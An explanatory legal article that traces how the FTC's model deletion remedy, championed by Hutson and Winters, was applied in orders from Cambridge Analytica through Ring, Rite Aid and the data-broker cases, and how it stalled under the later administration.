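# How Jevan Hutson's case for model deletion fared in later FTC orders

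## What did Hutson and Winters argue about model deletion?

Model deletion is a legal remedy in which a regulator or court orders a company to destroy data it had no right to collect or use, along with the AI models it built with that data. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, first ordered it in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to Goland's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), companies that broke the rules on collecting data had until then faced deletion of the data and possibly a fine.

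The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. It also enforces the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on collecting data from children under 13. Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *The Deletion Remedy* that the agency settles almost all of its privacy cases. These cases usually end in a consent order, a binding order that a company accepts without a contested ruling. Judges have therefore had few chances to rule on what the FTC may demand.

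In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, published in the Georgetown Law Technology Review in 2024, Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argued that the FTC had found the right remedy in model deletion and that it and other enforcers should use it more. Hutson is a privacy lawyer who practised at Hintze Law and now directs the Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic at the University of Washington. Winters had worked on AI at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

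### Why deleting the data is not enough

To train a model, a developer runs data through an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the model's errors. The finished model consists largely of those weights. If a company erases every photograph it used to train a face recognition system, the system will still match faces as well as before, because it does not look up the photographs. The law professor Tiffany Li called what remains an "algorithmic shadow". In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad compare removing personal data from a trained model to removing "one drop of paint from an entire mural".

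An order to delete only the data leaves several problems. Some models can reproduce parts of their training data, including names and addresses, so the disclosure that the law was meant to prevent can still happen. A company can also use a model to guess a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, even if that person was not in the training data. And the company keeps most of what it wanted the data for, because it usually collects photographs or browsing records to build a product, and it still has the product. Wilf-Townsend adds that an existing model can help its owner train the next one.

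Disgorgement is an older legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from the wrong, even if the victim lost less. FTC officials borrowed the word because the reasoning is similar. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, wrote with two colleagues that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm they developed with it.

Model deletion differs from disgorgement of profits in two ways. Disgorged profits can go to the people a company harmed, whereas deleting a model gives nothing to the people whose data went into it. Disgorgement also requires a calculation, usually of the net profit attributable to the wrong. The FTC's model deletion orders involve no such calculation, and Wilf-Townsend bases his criticism of the remedy on that omission.

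The difference has a legal advantage, though. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, under which the agency seeks injunctions in court, does not let it recover money for past wrongs. The ruling came just as the FTC was starting to order companies to delete models. Wilf-Townsend, who cites Hutson and Winters on this point, concludes that the ruling should not affect model deletion, because the remedy is not monetary and it governs future use of the model.

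### The three orders

Hutson and Winters started from three FTC cases. In the first, Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data through an app called the GSRApp. The FTC (2019) alleged that the company, its chief executive Alexander Nix and the app's developer Aleksandr Kogan had falsely told users that the app collected no identifiable information. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app directly, and through them the company also obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). Cambridge Analytica used the data to train algorithms for targeting advertisements.

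The FTC's *Final Order*, issued on November 25, 2019, required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that it had derived from the data "in whole or in part". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do this, and thirty days to confirm it in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. If a government agency, such as the British data protection regulator, held any of the material, the company could wait to destroy it until the agency returned it.

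The FTC decided the Cambridge Analytica case unopposed, rather than by a consent order. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, answered neither the complaint nor the motion for judgment. So the founding precedent shows that the agency was willing to write such an order, but it is weak evidence of how a working business would respond to one.

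Everalbum, the second company, did have a working business, a photo storage app called Ever that grouped pictures by the faces in them. It used customers' photographs to develop face recognition that it also offered to other businesses. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over face recognition, and that it had kept photographs it said it would delete when users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

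The settlement introduced the phrase "affected work product", which recurs in later orders. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines it as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the affected work product and the numerical representations of faces it had made without express consent. Each deletion required its own sworn statement. If another legal duty required the company to keep anything, such as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to describe what it was keeping and why.

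The words "in part" mattered because Everalbum had combined its users' faces with publicly available datasets, as Wilf-Townsend points out, and the definition covered the resulting models in full. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the decision "an important course correction". He had dissented in 2019 when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, objecting that the company would keep a predictive algorithm that unlawfully collected data had made more valuable.

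The third case, in March 2022, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The US government alleged that the app had collected children's personal information in breach of COPPA. The companies accepted a court order and a $1.5 million civil penalty. The order defined affected work product as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with personal information collected from children through the Kurbo program. WW and Kurbo had 90 days to destroy it and to swear that they had.

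### The argument and its difficulties

Hutson and Winters first argue that model deletion would deter violations. A large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and can still profit from the violation if it keeps the model. Losing the model makes that profit less likely. In a sentence that Wilf-Townsend quotes, they write that model deletion "would disincentivize wanton data extractionism and incentivizes dataset accountability". They hoped it would discourage harmful AI and what they call surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from the mass collection of personal data.

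This argument is based on incentives, and the three cases offer little evidence for or against it. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt. The Everalbum and Kurbo orders establish what those companies had to destroy, but they don't show that other companies then became more careful. The argument is still plausible, but only if companies think an enforcer is reasonably likely to catch them and ask for the model.

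"Dataset accountability" refers to a second effect, pressure on companies to record where their data came from. A company that knows which data went into which model can limit what it has to destroy, but without good records it is hard to show that a given model is clean. Winters told CyberScoop in 2023 to expect "an overinclusive set of data and of algorithms that they have to delete". On this view, the prospect of deletion gives companies a reason to keep good records even where no statute requires it.

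Hutson and Winters also argued that the remedy "levels the playing field for law enforcement". Wilf-Townsend gives one reason it might. An agency that relies on fines has to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy and work out how large a penalty would hurt a company whose misconduct is tied to a lucrative business. It can skip much of that calculation by ordering the model destroyed, if the model is a reasonable proxy for the company's gain.

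Hutson and Winters recommended that state and federal lawmakers write model deletion into statute, and that state and federal enforcers meanwhile use their existing powers more aggressively. No statute mentions the remedy by name. The FTC has relied on general powers, and when Wilf-Townsend reviewed the law in 2025, no company had challenged their use for this purpose. A statute would make such a challenge harder to win. Clearer privacy duties would also help. COPPA gives the FTC specific rules to enforce for children, but for adults the agency must usually prove that a practice was unfair or deceptive. Experts told CyberScoop that the lack of a federal privacy law for all ages limited the cases in which the FTC could seek deletion.

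Hutson and Winters conceded that model deletion is hard to carry out, and Wilf-Townsend counts their discussion among the three most detailed accounts of the remedy's downsides. One difficulty is that the phrase "in whole or in part" applies equally to a model built entirely on unlawful data and a model that contains a trace of it, and the company has to work out which of its products the phrase covers.

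Bought-in models complicate this further, because many companies take a base model from a larger supplier and adjust it with their own data. If the company's data was unlawful, the adjusted version must be deleted, but the supplier's original was never trained on that data. The company may have no way of knowing whether the supplier's own data was unlawful. A company could therefore read its order too narrowly in good faith.

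In all three cases, the FTC relied mainly on the company's own sworn statement to verify deletion. Perjury is a serious offense, and the FTC also reserved the right to demand records from Everalbum and interview its staff. But it did not require an independent expert to confirm that the models were gone or to look for copies. That placed a good deal of trust in a company the FTC had just accused of deceiving its customers.

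### Forecast or recommendation

In the passages that Wilf-Townsend quotes, Hutson and Winters praise model deletion, for example as "a unique and viable enforcement option", or describe what it *would* do if enforcers used it. They do not predict in those passages that it was about to become routine. In 2026, Hutson and his co-authors similarly described the 2024 article as welcoming a way to "meaningfully sanction" companies whose AI products rest on unlawful data collection. The forecast that deletion "could become a more routine approach" came from a journalist, Kate Kaye of the news site Protocol, in a passage that Pixel Envy reprinted in *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms*.

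Hutson and Winters recommended that the FTC order model deletion but did not predict that it would, so they would not be proved wrong if the agency stopped tomorrow. That would mean the agency had not taken their advice and the deterrent they described had never been properly tested. Events could more easily disprove their practical claims that the remedy was viable, that enforcers already had the power to use it, and that it could reach the companies whose behaviour most needed changing. Five tests bear on those claims and on how far anyone acted on the advice.

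1. How often do enforcers order model deletion? The starting point is three orders in a little over two years. The number means most when set against the cases in which an enforcer could have asked for the model and settled for less, as the FTC did with YouTube.

2. Does it survive new leadership? The FTC's commissioners vote on which cases to bring and which settlements to accept, and presidents choose the commissioners. The early signs were good: the Cambridge Analytica order dates from the chairmanship of Joseph Simons, a Trump appointee, and the Kurbo order from that of Lina Khan, whom President Biden appointed.

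3. Do courts or legislatures adopt it? Nobody contested the remedy in the first three cases, so they settle nothing about whether it would withstand a determined defendant. A reasoned judgment or a statute would count for much more than another settlement.

4. Does it reach a large company's core models? Everalbum was a small firm, and the Kurbo order concerned one children's program. Neither resembles an order against a model on which a major technology company's main business depends.

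5. Does anyone verify the deletion? A sworn statement is the minimum. Stronger proof would come from an outside examiner with access to the company's systems, able to trace copies and later versions of the model.

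## What did the Alexa, Ring and Rite Aid orders require to be deleted?

On May 31, 2023, the FTC announced two settlements with Amazon, a much larger company than any it had previously ordered to delete a model. One concerned the Alexa voice assistant and the other concerned Ring, Amazon's home security camera business. Only the Ring order requires the company to destroy any models, though commentators often describe both as model deletion.

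### Alexa

The Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf under COPPA and Section 5. It alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, although COPPA lets a company keep a child's data only as long as reasonably needed for the purpose it was collected for. It also alleged that Amazon told Alexa users they could delete their recordings and location data, but sometimes failed to delete everything they asked it to. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

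The FTC also said that the recordings had helped Amazon get the Alexa algorithm to understand children. Three commissioners wrote in a joint statement that Amazon was not alone in "seeking to amass data to refine its machine learning models" (quoted in SafeWise's *What Amazon's FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa*). The case therefore looked like a good candidate for model deletion, which the FTC had obtained a year earlier over children's data in the Kurbo app.

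The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) is narrower. It requires Amazon to delete voice and location data when a user has requested it, and a child's personal information when a parent has requested it. Amazon also had six months to set up a process for finding child profiles unused for at least 18 months. It must delete the child's data within 90 days of finding such a profile, unless a parent asks it to keep the data or the child starts using the profile again.

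A separate clause covers any "Data Product", which the order defines as "any model, derived data, or other tool developed using" the voice, location or children's data. After Amazon has processed a deletion, it may not use the deleted information for "the creation or improvement of any Data Product", but this "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data Product created prior to" the deletion. If a parent asks Amazon in September to delete a child's recordings, Amazon can keep using a speech model it trained on them in August, though it can't train a model on them in October. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington kept this exception when it entered the order in July.

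The Alexa order therefore required Amazon to delete data and limited future training, but it did not require Amazon to destroy any existing models. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre put both Amazon settlements on a page about "algorithm disgorgement", though its description of the Alexa settlement mentions only data. The law professor Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts three model deletion settlements in 2023, with Edmodo, Ring and Rite Aid, and leaves Alexa out.

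The Alexa order defines a Data Product broadly enough to have supported model deletion, even including services that the data improved. The parties used the definition only to restrict what Amazon could do later. Because they negotiated the text, the order doesn't show whether the FTC asked for deletion of the existing models and then gave way. Either way, as in the YouTube case, the agency could have sought model deletion and accepted less.

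The limit on future training applies to deletions under Section I, which covers inactive profiles, and Sections IV(A) and IV(B), which cover public notices. The deletions that users and parents request are in Sections III(A) and III(B), so a literal reading would leave them outside the limit. This looks like a numbering error, but the court's version has the same numbering.

Neither of the order's deletion provisions requires a sworn statement that the data has been deleted. Amazon had 90 days to publish its retention and deletion practices. It must also run a privacy program for 20 years, with written risk assessments at least once a year. The program covers location data but not voice recordings.

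### Ring and Edmodo

Nine days before the Amazon cases, the FTC announced a settlement with Edmodo, an online education platform. The agency alleged that Edmodo had collected and used children's data without notifying parents directly or obtaining their verifiable consent. According to Lee, the order required Edmodo to destroy the improperly collected data and any affected work product, which it defined much as the Kurbo order had. The order therefore used model deletion in its established form.

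The FTC brought the Ring case, which concerned adults as well as children, under Section 5. It alleged that Ring advertised its cameras as a secure way to watch private areas of the home while giving hundreds of employees and contractors almost unrestricted access to customers' videos, including footage from bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also alleged that weak security let hackers take over cameras, and that some hackers taunted children with racist slurs while others threatened a family with physical harm if it didn't pay a ransom.

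Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds. After the *AMG* ruling, the FTC could not have won that money under Section 13(b). According to the order, the two sides settled to avoid a longer process in which the FTC would first bring an administrative case and then sue for money under Section 19 of the FTC Act.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) defines "affected work product" more narrowly than the Everalbum order did. The term covers models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part from review and annotation" of certain recordings. Annotation means labelling what a video contains so that a model can learn from the labels. A recording counts only if Ring collected it before March 1, 2018 and its employees or contractors reviewed and annotated it for research and development. Videos that customers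 had made public, or had expressly agreed to share for research, don't count.

The definition also covers only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as products of that work. Hutson and Winters had hoped that model deletion would push companies to keep good records, but under this definition, poor records could reduce the number of models Ring had to delete. The word "reasonably" means Ring could not simply decline to look, but the FTC would have to know a good deal about Ring's development history to challenge which models it identified.

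Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", a phrase the order does not define. To do so, its chief executive had to identify the model in a sworn statement and explain why deletion was infeasible, relying on personal knowledge or on experts. Erasing a file of weights is usually easy, so the exception would matter most where Ring had built an old model into other products or used it to develop newer ones. Ring would also lose the most from deletion in those cases.

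Ring had 30 days from June 16, 2023, when the court entered the order, to delete the annotated recordings. It had 90 days to delete the affected work product and all face embeddings (numerical representations of faces) it had collected before March 2018, and to confirm the deletions in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order also requires an independent assessor to review Ring's privacy and security program every two years, but the review doesn't have to cover the deletion of models.

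The FTC's public description of the Ring order was broader than the order's text. Its press release said Ring would have to delete "any customer videos" it had obtained before 2018 and work products derived from them. EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023) quotes another version, in which Ring would delete models and algorithms derived from videos "it unlawfully reviewed". Neither version mentions that the duty to delete depended on annotation, or that Ring could plead infeasibility.

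Still, the FTC got Ring, which is owned by one of the largest technology companies, to accept model deletion. This is some evidence for Hutson and Winters's claim that the remedy was viable beyond small firms. It is weaker evidence that the remedy could threaten such a company's main products, because the order covered only models that Ring could trace to recordings more than five years old.

### How Rite Aid's system went wrong

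Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition from two outside vendors in hundreds of its pharmacies to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the complaint the FTC (2023) filed on December 19, Rite Aid and its vendors built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and it generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Many were of poor quality, such as stills from security cameras or phone photographs of a video monitor.

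Cameras captured customers entering or moving through a store, and the software compared their faces with the watchlist. It scored each possible match by how likely the two pictures were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones. Most watchlist entries included the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant that staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

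The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it generated more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Between December 2019 and July 2020 it generated more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. Employees once called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

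Rite Aid did not test the technology's accuracy before using it, even though its first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It also had no procedure for tracking how often the system was wrong. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, which made them more likely to be false.

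The FTC alleged that this use of facial recognition was unfair under Section 5, and that Rite Aid had also violated a 2010 data security order. The FTC announced no payment. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

### What Rite Aid had to give up

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores, pharmacies and online shops for five years. After that, Rite Aid can use it only if it first sets up a monitoring program. During the ban, the same condition applies to other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition. Rite Aid must assess the risk of errors, including whether they would affect people of a particular race or sex more than others, and how employees might act on them.

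The deletion clause covers every photograph and video of consumers that Rite Aid used or collected in operating the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy all of it and confirm this in a sworn statement. As written, the clause is much stricter than Ring's because it has no exception for technical infeasibility and isn't limited to models that the company can reasonably identify.

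The order also covers copies held by third parties. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify every non-government third party that had received the images or anything derived from them, and instruct it to delete them. It had to send each one the complaint and the order, demand written confirmation, and forward any reply to the FTC within ten days. Because government bodies were exempt, a police department that had received pictures from the watchlist could keep them.

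These third parties had not agreed to the settlement, and Lee points out that it is unclear what would happen if one refused. She suggests that a refusal might give the FTC grounds for a separate case. Because Rite Aid had to pass on their replies, the FTC could at least learn which of them to investigate, which it could not learn from Rite Aid's own sworn statement.

All the earlier model deletion orders rested on allegations that a company had unlawfully obtained data, kept it, or let its staff review it. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC objected that the company had hidden the technology from its customers, but did not charge it with collecting their pictures illegally. The FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid used the system. The order therefore extends model deletion from companies that train models on mishandled data to companies that misuse AI.

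The extension is only partial, because the order does not require anyone to destroy the vendors' face-matching models unless the vendors trained them on Rite Aid's images. Lee cites Hutson and Winters among the advocates of a more direct approach, in which a regulator could destroy a model because it discriminates, even if its developer obtained all the training data lawfully.

### Lee's objection

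Lee argues that model deletion has become two remedies with different purposes. "Data-based" deletion responds to unlawful data. It rests on the same principle as disgorgement, and Lee compares it to the rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence, and anything the police derive from it, out of a criminal trial. "Use-based" deletion responds to a model that harms people, regardless of how its developer made it, and works more like a product recall. Lee discussed the argument with Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in August 2026.

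Lee accepts that either kind of deletion can be appropriate. Cambridge Analytica deceived people to collect data for its algorithms, so destroying the algorithms took away what it had wanted from the deception. Her example for use-based deletion is an experimental Amazon hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had one purpose, and Amazon's engineers could not be sure of removing the bias, so scrapping it made sense. Amazon did so itself.

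In Rite Aid's case, she argues, the FTC used data-based deletion against a harm that came from how the system was used. Rite Aid put cameras in its stores to catch shoplifters, not to gather training data, and the images were a by-product. Even with a perfectly accurate system, the company could have concentrated surveillance in nonwhite neighborhoods, and its employees could have overreacted to alerts. Destroying models trained on the images would not prevent either problem.

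Lee also objects that deleting models can harm the wrong companies. Rite Aid bought its technology and did not develop its own models, so it would lose nothing if models built from its images were deleted, and the deletion would not deter other companies in its position. If a vendor had used the images to improve a product, deletion would harm the vendor and possibly other customers who relied on that product and had no part in Rite Aid's conduct. Lee would often prefer an ordinary injunction against the harmful use.

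The best reply is that the watchlist itself was dangerous. Each entry linked a face to an accusation, often using a poor-quality picture, and Rite Aid had shared material with outside companies. A ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition would not stop another business from using the same pictures, or the face data derived from them, to identify the same people. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy, so its assets might pass to new owners. Deleting the images and derived data removes that risk, whether or not Rite Aid loses anything by it.

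Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Lee's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks Lee could have said more about the FTC's role as a consumer protection agency and its loss of monetary remedies in 2021. She suggests that some commissioners may have been developing model deletion as a replacement for those remedies. This helps explain why the agency applied it in a case with no payment, though it doesn't show that the remedy fit the wrongdoing. Kaminski also notes Lee's concession that a recall-like deletion may be justified if the offense is egregious or the potential harm great.

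The Rite Aid order as a whole answers much of Lee's objection. The ban stops the harmful use directly, as the injunction she favors would, and the monitoring program addresses some of the human decisions that she says deletion does not. The program does not cover an employee who follows Black customers around without any software. *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (Winters, 2024) praises the settlement and also treats deletion as one measure among several, alongside notice to consumers and independent assessments.

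The reply is weaker as a defense of the clause on models. It justifies deleting the pictures and the face data, but a model that had learned from the pictures to match faces in general would not necessarily contain any accusation against the people in them. The FTC also identified no such model in the order, and Lee doubts that one existed. Rite Aid therefore shows that the FTC was willing to order model deletion for harmful use, but it provides little evidence about whether destroying a model would have prevented the harm.

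The four orders of 2023 divided data, models and uses as follows.

| Order | Destroyed | Only barred | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Data that users or parents asked Amazon to delete; children's data in inactive profiles | Building or improving models with that data after its deletion | All existing models |
| Edmodo | Improperly collected children's data and affected work product | Nothing in the deletion clause | Models built without children's data |
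| Ring | Annotated recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018; models identifiably built from the annotation, unless deletion was infeasible | Staff review of customers' recordings, with exceptions such as consent | Models built from other recordings |
| Rite Aid | Images from the facial recognition system; any data or models derived from them | Facial recognition in stores and online for five years | Vendors' models not trained on the images; copies held by government bodies |

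## Did model deletion become routine after 2023?

Between April 2024 and January 2025, the FTC finalized five settlements with companies that traded in people's location or browsing data. Four of them required the company to destroy models, bringing the number of such orders since 2019 to ten. Published accounts of the agency's work since President Trump returned to office in January 2025 mention no others.

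### The location and browsing cases

X-Mode Social, a data broker, sold precise location data from people's phones. The FTC alleged that until May 2023 the company failed to remove sensitive places from the raw data. The FTC's order, which became final in April 2024, gave X-Mode 90 days to destroy "any model, algorithm or derived data" that it had developed, "in whole or part", with location data it had collected without people's express consent. This includes audience segments, which are groups of people sorted by shared traits so that advertisers can target them.

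The X-Mode order was stricter about models than about the location data used to build them. The company could keep some of the data if it obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive in time, but it had no such option for the models.

The case against InMarket Media, which used location data to target advertising, began in the same month as X-Mode's but ended differently. The FTC's order required InMarket to delete location data and "all audience segments created using" it, but did not mention models or algorithms. InMarket could therefore delete every segment and keep the software that had produced them. The FTC's press releases do not show this difference. They said InMarket would have to delete "any products produced from this data" and described the X-Mode order in similar terms. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Finalizes Deal Blocking Sensitive Location Data Tracking* (2024) reported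 that InMarket could no longer license or sell products trained on sensitive information, but a company can obey such a ban without deleting the products.

The FTC alleged that Avast, which makes antivirus software, sold browsing data to more than 100 third parties through its subsidiary Jumpshot after claiming its products would block online tracking. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. When the FTC announced the settlement in February 2024, it listed "Data and Model Deletion" among the terms.

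The final FTC order gave Avast 20 days to delete the browsing data that Jumpshot had received, along with any models, algorithms or software that Jumpshot had developed from it. Avast also had to instruct Jumpshot's customers to delete the data and any models they had derived from it. Jumpshot had closed in January 2020, more than four years before the order, so losing Jumpshot's models probably had little effect on Avast. The deletion clause does not cover models that Avast built itself.

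The last two orders became final in January 2025. The FTC (2025) alleged that Gravy Analytics used virtual boundaries on a map to identify people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship, and sold lists of them. The order against the company and its subsidiary Venntel repeats X-Mode's definition of a Data Product and its 90-day deadline. But Gravy Analytics could keep a Data Product if it had records showing that people had consented, or if it made both the product and the underlying data anonymous or non-sensitive. It is fairly clear how to make a list of people anonymous, but a trained model may never have identified anyone. The company could argue that it was free to keep such a model once it had made the underlying data anonymous or non-sensitive.

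The other January order concerned Mobilewalla, a broker that the FTC accused of selling location data without taking reasonable steps to verify consent. The order's definition covers models, algorithms and any "other tool" developed with the data. The law firm Davis+Gilbert summarized both January orders as requiring the companies to destroy all their data products.

Models and audience segments were presumably part of what the three brokers sold, so these orders affected a company's main business more directly than the Ring order had, although none of the brokers was a large AI developer. The orders did less about copies outside the companies. X-Mode and Gravy Analytics had to tell recent customers that the FTC required the data to be deleted, but unlike Avast, they did not have to instruct customers to delete models.

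In Avast's case, the FTC again accepted the company's sworn statement that the models were gone. An independent assessor must review Avast's privacy program every two years for 20 years, but these reviews do not cover the deletion clause. In the reviews, the assessor may not rely primarily on the word of Avast's management.

### Ten orders in five years

The table lists each order by the year it became final, so Rite Aid, which settled in December 2023, appears under 2024. The right-hand column lists cases where the FTC could plausibly have asked for model deletion but did not obtain it.

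| Year | Orders requiring model deletion | Comparable cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | YouTube, Facebook |
| 2021 | Everalbum | |
| 2022 | Kurbo | |
| 2023 | Edmodo, Ring | Alexa |
| 2024 | Rite Aid, X-Mode, Avast | InMarket |
| January 2025 | Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla | Cognosphere |

On a University of Washington School of Law podcast in 2026, Hutson estimated that the FTC had used model deletion "upwards of nine times" since 2019. The ten orders in the table support that estimate, and all of them also appear in Wilf-Townsend's review.

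The total includes orders whether or not the company had any models to destroy. It would be nine without Rite Aid, where Lee doubts that such a model existed. Someone who relied on the FTC's press releases might add InMarket and reach eleven. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, a report for the news service MLex, also name General Motors among the companies whose settlements involved deleting data or algorithms. But their list includes Amazon, and the Alexa order left existing models alone, so being on the list is not enough to add General Motors to the total.

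Model deletion orders became more frequent in 2023. The FTC obtained its first three between November 2019 and March 2022, and announced the other seven between May 2023 and December 2024. Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that model deletion appeared to be "an established and regular part of the FTC's toolkit", which is a fair description of the second period.

Even then, the FTC did not use the remedy automatically. Comparable cases show this better than the remedy's share of all FTC privacy cases, because many of those involve no model. In 2019 the FTC did not require Facebook to give up technology derived from data it had misused for face recognition. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC settled with the video game company Cognosphere. Wilf-Townsend found no sign that the FTC had sought model deletion there, although it accused the company of collecting some data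 unlawfully.

The FTC had considered making the practice more permanent. In August 2022 it began work on a possible regulation about commercial surveillance and raised the idea of "a remedy that forbids companies from profiting from unlawful practices" involving automated systems. In 2025, Wilf-Townsend found no regulation on model deletion, so the practice depended on whoever the commissioners were at the time.

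### The FTC under the Trump administration

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI a policy goal. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told the FTC to review all its final orders and consent decrees, and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta (2026) says in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, that this has led the agency to bring fewer cases about what AI products can do, though it still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

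The instruction to review orders also covers the model deletion orders, but it came late for them. The 90-day period in the Gravy Analytics order, one of the last two, had ended by the time the plan appeared. If the FTC set aside one of the ten orders now, it would free the company from its remaining duties but could not restore a model the company had already destroyed.

#### Rytr

The FTC first acted on the plan in a case that had nothing to do with unlawful data. Rytr sells an AI writing tool, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that customers could use it to produce large numbers of false reviews. According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the resulting consent order barred Rytr from offering any AI service that could generate consumer reviews, and imposed reporting and record-keeping duties. The law firm's summary doesn't mention model deletion.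 The FTC had little reason to order deletion, since its two charges concerned what the tool could write, not how Rytr had obtained its training data.

On December 22, 2025, the commissioners voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. They concluded that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. It did not allege that Rytr had produced deceptive marketing itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers would use it to break the law. They reasoned that an order without a violation burdened innovation and gave the public no benefit. They drew on a 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, who had warned that the case "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

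This reasoning is compatible with an order like Everalbum's, in which the FTC accused the company itself of deceiving its users. It is harder to reconcile with the use-based deletion that Lee describes, in which a regulator destroys a model because of the harm it does. An agency that won't restrict a writing tool because customers might misuse it is unlikely to order a model destroyed for the same reason. Parker Poe also reports that the FTC believes remedies must be proportionate to demonstrated harms, which a company could cite against a broad deletion clause.

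#### OkCupid, Match and Meador's remarks

On March 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and Match Group Americas, two dating app companies it had accused of deceptive data practices, the kind of charge that had led to model deletion in earlier cases. Hughes and Whitford report that the settlement requires no payment and no deletion of data. It forbids the companies from misrepresenting how and why they collect and process data, and what their privacy controls do. The settlement still needed a court's approval when it was announced.

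On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said at a privacy conference in Washington that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that "all options are definitely on the table" but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Meador also told MLex that the OkCupid settlement was law enforcement rather than regulation in advance, and that the agency did not want to regulate data privacy through its settlements.

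Meador did not say who considers deletion extreme, and one commissioner's remarks do not bind the agency. His remarks still matter at a commission that had decided the Rytr case with two votes. His condition that a remedy must solve the problem is close to Lee's argument. Model deletion could meet that condition where a company had deceived people to get training data, but less easily in a case like Rite Aid's.

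#### Different cases as well as different remedies

The lack of new model deletion orders is partly due to the kinds of cases the FTC now brings. None of the recent AI cases in DiResta's review involves model deletion, and most concern false promises to customers. For example, the FTC accused Workado of claiming that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, when the company's own tests had found about 53 percent for non-academic writing. The order restricts what Workado may claim about its products. The FTC did not allege that Workado had obtained its data unlawfully, so it had no data-based reason to order the model deleted.

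Privacy cases about adults may also become rarer. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, says in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, one that many people do not consider when they buy. This matters legally because a false statement is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is likely to affect consumers' choices. If the FTC more often decides that a broken privacy promise does not meet that test, it will have fewer violations like Everalbum's to remedy.

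Model deletion could return most easily in children's privacy cases, because Mufarrige calls children's privacy a top priority and COPPA was the basis for the Kurbo and Edmodo orders. So far there is little sign of it. Mufarrige describes a case against Apitor, a toy maker that the FTC accused of sharing children's data with a company in China, and another against the operator of the messaging app Sendit, but he does not mention model deletion in either. The Sendit case was still in court in March 2026.

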